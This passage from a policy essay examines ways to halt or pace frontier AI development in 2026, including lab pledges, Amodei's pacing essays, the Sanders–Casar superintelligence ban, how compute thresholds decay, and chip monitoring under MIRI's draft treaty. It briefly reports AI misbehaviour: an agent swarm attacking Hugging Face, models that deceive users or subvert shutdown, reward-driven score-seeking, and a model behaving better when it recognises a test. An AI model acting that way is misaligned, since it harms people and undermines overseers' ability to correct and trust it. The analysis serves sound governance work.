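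Another weakness is that companies decide when their own promises apply. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for an industry pausing scheme, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until it had better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level. A week after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI had not said whether it agreed.

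On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

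In September, state lawmakers (New York State Assembly, 2026) called on AI laboratories to immediately negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development, with outside verification, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They said the framework would not replace action by states, the federal government or international bodies.

Amodei (2026) responded to the same problem on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It argues for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposes three steps. Companies would first let in outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic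 governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step makes a slowdown easier to check but does not slow anything. Amodei expected the second step to need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. He also writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even if every company carried out the whole plan, the result would be a delay. He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

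Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported support from both men the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a sceptical blog post. By early December Amodei had published a second essay, which proposed principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, these include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. The companies have taken some voluntary steps, but Pachocki's proposal in November and Kaplan's reply in December were still about what a common limit should measure.

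Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments needed to play a larger part. But companies that ask to be regulated may still be acting in their own interest. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of using talk of danger to suppress cheaper open-source competitors, and the industry analyst Holger Mueller wonders whether the company wants to freeze the market while it is ahead. Karpf thinks Amodei is right about the race but notes that this concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's listing. The companies' conduct is better evidence than their statements. The longest pause either company announced lasted weeks, even after the most alarming incidents the industry had known and with over a thousand of their own staff calling for a way to slow down.

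### Other ways development might stop

Professional norms can be stronger than formal agreements. Grace points out that almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, although many people find them attractive and no law forbids them. A norm can even outlast belief in the reasons for it if people expect to be punished for breaking it, or for failing to punish someone else who does. If building advanced AI became shameful, researchers might lose their standing, journals might refuse their papers and investors might stay away. Disapproval of human cloning, backed by laws, seems to have had such effects. But people can only disapprove of work they know about, so disapproval would do little to restrain a secret laboratory, and it would not restrain a state that treated the work as patriotic.

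Persuading researchers one at a time is hard because many already accept that the work is dangerous and do it anyway. Days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building these systems believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this above 10 percent within ten years. Hubinger stayed at the company. Someone in his position can reasonably think that the work will go ahead regardless and that a careful person should be involved. If many people reason that way, the company will lose hardly anyone, even if they are all sincere.

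Researchers' refusal to work may also matter less in future. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in early 2025. People still chose the problems and judged the results. But if a project needs fewer people, a larger share of the profession would have to refuse before it ran short of staff.

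Persuading the heads of laboratories might do more. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders would cause a decent slowdown, but admits to having little evidence for this. Events in 2026 partly test the guess, since several such leaders now say they are convinced, though so far they have mostly called for a slowdown rather than carried one out.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, would give companies a financial reason for caution instead of a moral one. Aguirre proposes the heaviest liability for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a victim could recover the full amount from any of the parties responsible, and in some cases executives could go to prison. A system that lacked one of the three properties could qualify for ordinary liability. Since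 courts already hold companies responsible for damage, legislators could clarify these rules faster than they could set up a new regulator. Aguirre hopes these risks would deter companies from building AGI until they could control it.

Liability could change what large companies do, but courts enforce it, so it is itself a kind of regulation. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth, so damage beyond that amount adds nothing to what it pays. A lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and a large enough disaster could leave no one to sue. Government laboratories might be immune. Aguirre concedes that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and adds a provision for judges to order dangerous training to stop, which is a small-scale ban.

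Investors might also withdraw because AI disappointed them. A crash in AI shares would make frontier training much harder to finance. So would a sudden shortage of chips or electricity, which Anthropic's June report mentions as a possible shock. Valuable technologies have sometimes gone undeveloped for years for no good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and by Grace's account nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. That delay eventually ended, and one caused by a crash could end too, because the chips and the knowledge would still be available to whoever next had the money, including governments. In May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology firms to use advanced AI on its classified networks, which suggests that at least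 one government would keep paying.

States could try to stop one another's AI development by sabotage, or deter it by threatening sabotage. Such attacks might set a programme back by years, but they would have to keep succeeding against every rival, and each one would risk war.

The last possibility is that current methods will stop improving. According to Anthropic's June report, progress that looks exponential may level off, perhaps because good research judgment does not come from adding more compute and data. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the neural-network design that all current frontier models use. Anthropic considered such a levelling off unlikely because no measured capability had yet shown one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is more doubtful, arguing that language models lack the physical understanding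 needed for AGI. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that Anthropic's figures mostly show faster programming under human supervision, not AI building its own successors.

If LeCun is right, there may be a long natural pause without any ban. But we couldn't rely on it, because nobody can predict when someone will have the missing idea. Recent events also give little reason to expect a pause. In September Amodei said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

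### Necessary is not the same as sufficient

None of these routes comes near the standard of 99 percent assurance over 50 years, which allows a total breach rate of about 0.02 percent a year. That supports the claim that regulation is necessary for near-certainty, but it gives no reason to think that regulation is sufficient.

A law is sufficient to halt advanced AI development only if four conditions hold. Governments must adopt it, it must cover every place where someone could build the forbidden system, inspectors must discover violations in time, and governments must act on what they find. If each condition has a 95 percent chance of holding throughout the period, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 81 percent. For that combined chance to reach 99 percent, each condition would need a chance of about 99.75 percent.

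The argument also requires "regulation" to mean a prohibition, which is easy to confuse with rules about how to develop AI. Most of what companies and politicians proposed in 2026 consisted of such rules, including assessments, audits, evaluators and limits on speed. A developer could follow all of them and still reach superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is one of the few current proposals for a prohibition.

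### Would a ban work or backfire?

Aguirre and Grace think that stopping is much more feasible than people assume. Aguirre argues that not building advanced AI is in one sense easy, because the only known method requires an enormous amount of computation on scarce equipment. He proposes initial limits of 10^27 operations on the total computation behind any model's output and 10^20 operations per second on the speed at which a model runs, both of which governments could adjust later. Chips would carry security features, similar to those that let an owner disable a stolen phone, so that the hardware could help to enforce the limits. Before any of this could begin, China and the United States would each have to decide that superintelligence was against its interests.

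Grace relies more on history, arguing that people often give up or slow down valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics, without a world government. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Officials also don't need to understand a field in detail to obstruct it. Badly designed rules tend to slow many things down at once, which is usually a fault but might not be in a law meant to halt AI development.

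Neither Aguirre nor Grace promises certainty. Aguirre writes that a hard limit could "likely" prevent runaway superintelligence, and expects the limit to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. Grace thinks the world probably won't avoid AGI forever, and that huge efforts might delay it by only a couple of years, though perhaps more. Grace also criticises treating a rule as worthless if it would miss a single dangerous project. That is a good reply to someone who asks whether a ban would be worth having, but it doesn't help someone who wants a guarantee, since a single project is enough to end a halt.

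Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected an attempt at regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that it would turn AI researchers against people concerned with safety. The second prediction looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when senior researchers signed a statement asking for the means to slow down. The first is still plausible, because the Trump administration did not support Anthropic's June proposal, and a government that enforced a real ban would have to accept large losses in a stock market that now depends heavily on AI.

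Opponents also have reasons to think a ban could make matters worse. Researchers who considered it foolish could move to a country that had not joined. Others could continue in a secret military laboratory, where fewer outsiders could point out a fatal mistake. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating would want to hurry to avoid falling behind, and one that believed they were complying might hurry to overtake them. Years of arguing over the rules would also take effort away from making AI safer.

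How much this matters depends on how many developers the ban stops and how many it drives to work in secret. Suppose five companies each have a 5 percent chance per year of building the forbidden system. A ban stops all five but provokes two states into starting secret programmes, each with a 3 percent chance per year. The total rate falls from 25 percent to 6 percent a year, so the ban delays the system considerably. But the chance that nobody builds it within 50 years is still only about 5 percent, and a hurried, secret programme that built it could be more dangerous than a company under public scrutiny.

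A ban would be needed even after most of the AI community had been convinced not to build the forbidden system, because one unconvinced laboratory could end the halt. This answers another objection, that a ban would be either impossible or superfluous. According to that objection, supporters could not pass a ban without first convincing most of the AI community, and few people would then want to build the system anyway.

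## What a law would have to forbid, and why a fixed limit wears out

A ban has to describe what it forbids clearly enough that developers can tell in advance whether a project is legal and officials can tell when to step in. Legislators can forbid an outcome, such as a system that surpasses people at most tasks; an input, which in practice means compute above a threshold; or an activity, such as research into more efficient training. Most detailed proposals combine these approaches.

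### Who can tell when someone is about to cross the line

An outcome definition comes closest to what supporters of a ban fear, but it works badly as a warning. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and by the time the first results come in, it may already exceed the limit. Kaplan writes that pretraining loss helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the reinforcement learning that follows can add a great deal of ability. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR.

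A regulator who tested only released models would be months behind developers. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. An unreleased model that Anthropic already had in September scores 181.8, and one from November scores 186.3.

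A compute threshold is much easier to apply in advance, because a developer has to reserve the chips and so knows roughly how large a run will be. For a standard language model, pretraining takes about six operations for each weight in use and each token, or fragment of text:

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of tokens

A model that uses 500 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, plus whatever reinforcement learning adds. An inspector who cannot see the model can estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. If the two totals disagree, the inspector has a reason to ask questions. Neither total measures what the finished model can do, so the threshold is only a proxy for danger.

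Researchers usually know what they are working on but not where it will lead. The inventors of the Transformer, for example, were trying to improve machine translation. To enforce a ban on activities, officials would have to read code and understand it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a partial solution. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors could check that developers use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, even if the inspectors did not know what it was for. Harmless new ideas would also be off limits until somebody approved them, although the draft agreement exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

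### The lawyer's objection

Lawyers who know how technology companies handle regulation see a practical problem with defining banned AI by its outcomes. A law against "AI that could cause human extinction" may express the aim well, but a company's lawyers will look for a way around it. They can argue that the system is not general enough to count, that its builders did not expect it to surpass people, or that no accepted test exists. Even if all these arguments failed in court, the company could finish training in the meantime.

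Vagueness is a stronger objection when the penalty is prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a ban on "superintelligence" with no further detail would clearly be open to that challenge.

Supporters reply that people can campaign for a ban on superintelligence and leave drafters to list its precursors or features in the law. The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, for example, named particular models and described others by features such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount, so anyone could compare a rifle with the list. It also prohibited most new magazines holding more than ten rounds.

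Manufacturers went on selling similar rifles without the listed features, and powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles had been legal all along. How well a list works depends on how closely the features are connected to the harm, and a bayonet mount has little to do with how many people someone can shoot. The magazine limit was better in this respect. A compute threshold is more like that limit, since officials can count operations and larger training runs generally produce more capable models.

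Drafters could also add a general clause forbidding any other route to the same result. This would bring back the vagueness, but it would cover methods nobody had thought of when the list was written. It would probably be more useful in a treaty than in a criminal court, because governments that share a fear of superintelligence can act on their own judgement, while a prosecutor has to persuade a jury.

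### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill combines a definition based on outcomes, a list of precursors and a compute threshold.

The permanent part of the bill uses the outcome definition and would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

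Three weeks earlier the wording had been broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the day the two lawmakers announced their plan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Astra had reached human level, the proposed ban may have covered it.

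Limiting the law to systems that beat people in most domains makes that outcome less likely. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as a domain, which people to compare the system with, and how to treat a model that easily beats people at mathematics but fails at something a child can do.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the deception clause could outlaw many models already on sale. According to the 2025 draft agreement, existing models were lying to their users despite their developers' best efforts. A usable version would have to specify how much deception counts, and in what kind of test.

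Sanders and Casar's documents differ on how the law would treat systems that can subvert shutdown commands. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release of 3 September, lists them among the systems the law would ban. In the summary from the same day, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability. A company with such a model would be committing a crime under the first version, but would have to fix the model under the second.

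The compute threshold applies to a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI, which covers any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. Work on these systems would have to stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

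The department would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department on international agreements to ban it. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the two call the "corporate death penalty".

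The clearest rule in the bill therefore applies only until the department is ready. After that, prevention would depend on the outcome definition, the precursors and the officials who review companies' plans. Advance review helps with the timing problem, because officials could reject a project that seemed too likely to produce superintelligence without proving that it would. But they could also approve almost everything. President Trump told the United Nations the week the bill was introduced that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a department run on that view would probably reject few projects.

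Several current employees of AI companies support the bill. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

### Where proposals put the number

The limits in current laws and proposals differ by a factor of a million. The costs below assume $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilisation.

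| Law or proposal | Operations | What applies above the limit | Cost of a run at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's draft treaty (2023) | 10^21 | Safety rules | $2,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft (2025) | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring | $22,000 |
| Miotti's draft treaty, and the institute's draft | 10^24 | Ban | $2 million |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026 bill) | 10^25 | Pause until rules are ready | $22 million |
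| California and New York laws on frontier AI | 10^26 | Safety duties | $225 million |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Ban | $2.2 billion |

The institute's ban at 10^24 operations is strict even by the standards of 2025. The institute estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both were freely downloadable, and neither was the best model of its day. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

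The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running them unmonitored at 25 percent utilisation, an owner could break the rule on approval in about a month, by performing 10^22 operations, but would need about eight years to reach the level of the ban, 10^24.

The draft sets low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and it treats a limit that is too high as much worse than one that is too low. It also predicts that models trained at the limit will become more capable over time, so it would let the parties change the thresholds later. A 2025 Senate bill on evaluating advanced AI, whose threshold is 10^26 operations, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. Any such procedure could be too slow if training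 methods improve quickly.

### How a threshold decays

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose a dangerous system would take C operations to train today, the legal limit is L, and the compute required falls by a factor of g each year. Developers will be able to train the dangerous system legally after

t = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln g years

If C is 10^26, different limits last for the following number of years:

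| Legal limit | Progress of 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

Tightening a limit therefore adds rather little time. At threefold progress, each tenfold cut adds 2.1 years, and at sixtyfold it adds less than seven months. How long a limit lasts depends just as much on C, which is unknown. If a dangerous system needs 10^28 operations, a limit of 10^24 lasts 8.4 years at threefold progress, but if 10^25 is enough, it lasts only 2.1 years.

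Barnett reports estimates of progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ mainly because researchers were measuring different things.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results on standard tests of predicting text, from language models built between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a formula to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy had halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. This method does not capture improvements in reinforcement learning, since a model can become much better at solving problems without becoming better at predicting text.

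Ho and a different group of colleagues got a figure of about sixfold in late 2025. They combined many benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same score. Benchmarks reflect more of what a finished model can do, although developers can also train for them.

The sixtyfold estimate is by Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2025 draft agreement. He looked at how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability had fallen. This is progress in catching up, which includes whatever a latecomer can learn from the leaders, for example by training on a stronger model's answers.

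Which of these rates matters for a ban depends on whether AI at the forbidden level already exists. The institute's limit is far below existing models, so developers who stayed within it could use those models to train their own, and the catch-up rate might apply to them. No superintelligence exists to be used this way, so the lower estimates are probably the better guide for a ban on superintelligence, at least if research continues at roughly its past rate.

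An average also hides sudden jumps. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' worth of progress at the threefold rate. If someone made an equally large advance just after a 10^24 limit took effect, the limit would last 2.4 years instead of 4.2. Governments could plan for steady progress by lowering the limit every year, but they might get no warning of a sudden advance. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

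Lowering the limit also works only until it reaches ordinary computers. A single H100 running for a year at 25 percent utilisation performs about 8 × 10^21 operations. At threefold yearly progress, a system that needs 10^26 operations today would come within that chip's yearly capacity in just under nine years, and at sixfold in a little over five. One chip might not have enough memory, so the real date could be later. Barnett concludes that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

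### Whether a ban would slow the progress that undermines it

All of these estimates come from years when companies were spending more and more on AI research. Under a ban, investors would have less reason to fund ideas that nobody could legally use at full scale. Researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments, which now use most research compute.

A more technical reason to expect a slowdown is that many new methods save little compute in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Under a cap of 10^24, developers could not get the gains that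 appear only above the cap, or test which ideas would produce them. Researchers may therefore achieve less under a fixed cap than past progress suggests, because that progress was made while training runs were growing.

However, someone who broke the cap would still get the larger gains immediately if the method worked. The cap would make the forbidden run more of a gamble, because nobody could have tried the method at an intermediate size.

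A fixed limit would last only if progress slowed greatly. If a ban cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gap between the limit and the dangerous system would close in about 11 years. For the gap to last 50 years, the compute requirement could fall by no more than about a tenth each year, which would mean almost ending progress in the field. This is why the institute's draft restricts research as well as training.

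AI's own contribution to research may have the opposite effect. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic. The company's safety policy counts acceleration as dramatic when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the investigation, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

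A ban on large training runs would leave existing models in use. If people could legally use them to develop better algorithms, progress might continue with far fewer human researchers. Doubling the pace would fit two years of threefold progress into one, a ninefold gain, and the 10^24 limit would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2. Automated researchers need chips for experiments just as people do, so a cap on experiments would slow them too. But a law that capped only the largest runs would leave plenty of room for smaller ones.

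### Distributed training and inference scaling

Developers normally train a frontier model on thousands of chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, chips at separate sites work on one model and exchange results less often, so slower connections are enough. A limit on total operations still applies if the law adds up the work at every site. But a rule about cluster size, which inspectors would use to find large runs, does not limit how many small clusters can work together.

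Barnett describes several ways governments could respond. They could limit an unmonitored cluster's total memory as well as its speed, which would make it harder to train large models there, or lower its permitted size. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Lower limits would bring more ordinary users under inspection, and a capable adversary might be able to disguise the traffic. Barnett considers the spread of distributed training difficult to reverse.

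The law would also have to define a single training run, because developers often take an existing model and train it further. If the law counted only the operations in the latest round, a developer could exceed the limit in stages without breaking the law. The count would have to include the operations used to train every model that went into the new one.

Inference scaling is a different problem because it adds nothing to training compute. A "reasoning" model works through a problem at length before answering, and it often does better with more time. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, depending on how much computation they use to answer. A training limit might prevent someone from building a larger model but not from running a smaller one for much longer.

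How serious this is depends on how much extra running time a dangerous result would take. Barnett points out that if it takes an enormous amount, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors are already watching. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so if a modest amount were enough, governments would have to monitor much smaller machines and what people do with them. The institute's draft concentrates on training partly because controls on running models would be more invasive. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second does apply to running a model, but it equals the full speed of about 100,000 H100s, so it would prevent some very large deployments and leave nearly all present uses alone.

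### When the frontier slips under the limit

A limit of 10^26 operations may no longer cover all frontier models. Kaplan confirmed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models stayed below it, including some that had advanced the frontier. California and New York use 10^26 to decide which models count as frontier models and so fall under their safety laws. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 instead.

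Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capabilities mainly to algorithmic progress. A company that put no limit on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use so much of it. This suggests that a limit on a company's total compute might be harder to outgrow than a limit on each run.

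backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for most treaties that depend on verifying compute. The Plan A proposal, for example, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less compute than its planners thought, more clusters are large enough. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods had since become three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10^26.

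Nesov's figures are guesses, but either way the disclosure mainly weakens thresholds near 10^26. The institute's limit of 10^24 is a hundred times lower, so it is less affected, though the lower thresholds have a smaller safety margin than they seemed to have.

A law could avoid the problem by limiting something closer to capability. In November Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss, which sums up broad ability in one number, does not max out as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. It would also suit a halt, because a developer can watch the loss fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit.

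Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning, as figures for four OpenAI models show. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
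| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. METR found a similar mismatch in 2026. Since the start of the year, OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, but its capability scores had not sped up by as much.

Another drawback is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could change the training in ways that raised the loss without harming the finished product. Making a model worse at a broad set of useful tasks would reduce sales. A company could instead cheat on tests of those tasks, but auditors would have a better chance of noticing that. OpenAI also measured its published losses on its own code, so a limit that applied to every company would need a shared body of text on which to measure loss.

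Kaplan still worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score above all else. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would.

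According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including its general capability, its ability to escape monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would test unreleased models, and companies would wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research. These rules would pace development and would be harder to make obsolete than a compute limit. But a halt has to stop anyone from training the forbidden model, and most of these tests begin after training.

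## Finding and monitoring the chips

A limit on compute works only if officials know where the chips are and how people use them. The most detailed plan for monitoring this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would put the United States and China on an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later, and create a Coalition Technical Body to keep records and coordinate inspections.

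*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, divides the work into tracking new chips, finding the ones people already own, and making sure that monitored chips aren't used for anything forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could manage the tracking and monitoring with current technology. As dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, they expect the search for existing chips to be the first of the three to fail.

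### From the factory to the off switch

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would track every AI chip from the manufacture of its processor and memory, through testing and assembly, to its installation in a declared data center. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could normally trade chips with one another, but the technical body would usually refuse sales to non-members. The rules are stricter for chip-making machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country left the agreement. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

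Tracking the chips is realistic because they have few suppliers. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and MIRI thinks only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. No other company can match TSMC's capacity for the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. If tracking failed, governments could close these plants.

Chips already in use are harder to deal with. Each member state would have 120 days to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. A well-funded university laboratory has about 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. States would give the technical body a register of the chips' location, type, number and network connections, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. They would need approval to move any chips and would have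 to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

An appendix to the draft agreement gives a timetable for the search and shows how long each size of cluster would take to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations.

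| Cluster size (H100s) | Deadline for registering it | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

These times assume low-precision arithmetic at half of peak speed, which makes the chips four times as fast as in the earlier cost estimates. For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls just before a cluster could finish a forbidden run. A cluster of 100,000 chips could finish one on the first morning, so governments would need to find it before the agreement took effect. The timetable also conflicts with the 120-day rule, since it allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years is more believable, because the drafters expect clusters below 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

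Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. People could still run existing models, so inspectors would mainly need to tell inference from training. One method is to limit connection speeds between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so a cluster with slow connections can serve customers but is nearly useless for training a large model.

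Another method is to monitor electricity use. Chips training a model together calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites work by Kimpson and colleagues that used this rhythm to distinguish training from inference at a data center's meter. Parshall reports that the same approach works further up the electricity network.

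Inspectors could also ask operators to declare what their chips had been doing, and then rerun some of that work to check whether the results matched. Anyone planning a training run of more than 10^22 operations would have to hand over the code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site before it could begin.

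If the technical body decided that it could not trust the checks at a site, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. This rule means the agreement could start before the monitoring technology was ready. But each time the technology failed, people would lose computing power they were using for legal purposes, so governments might feel pressure to accept a doubtful check.

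A state that suspected another of hiding chips could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. No state would have to accept more than 20 a year. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no state requested a challenge inspection in that convention's first 25 years.

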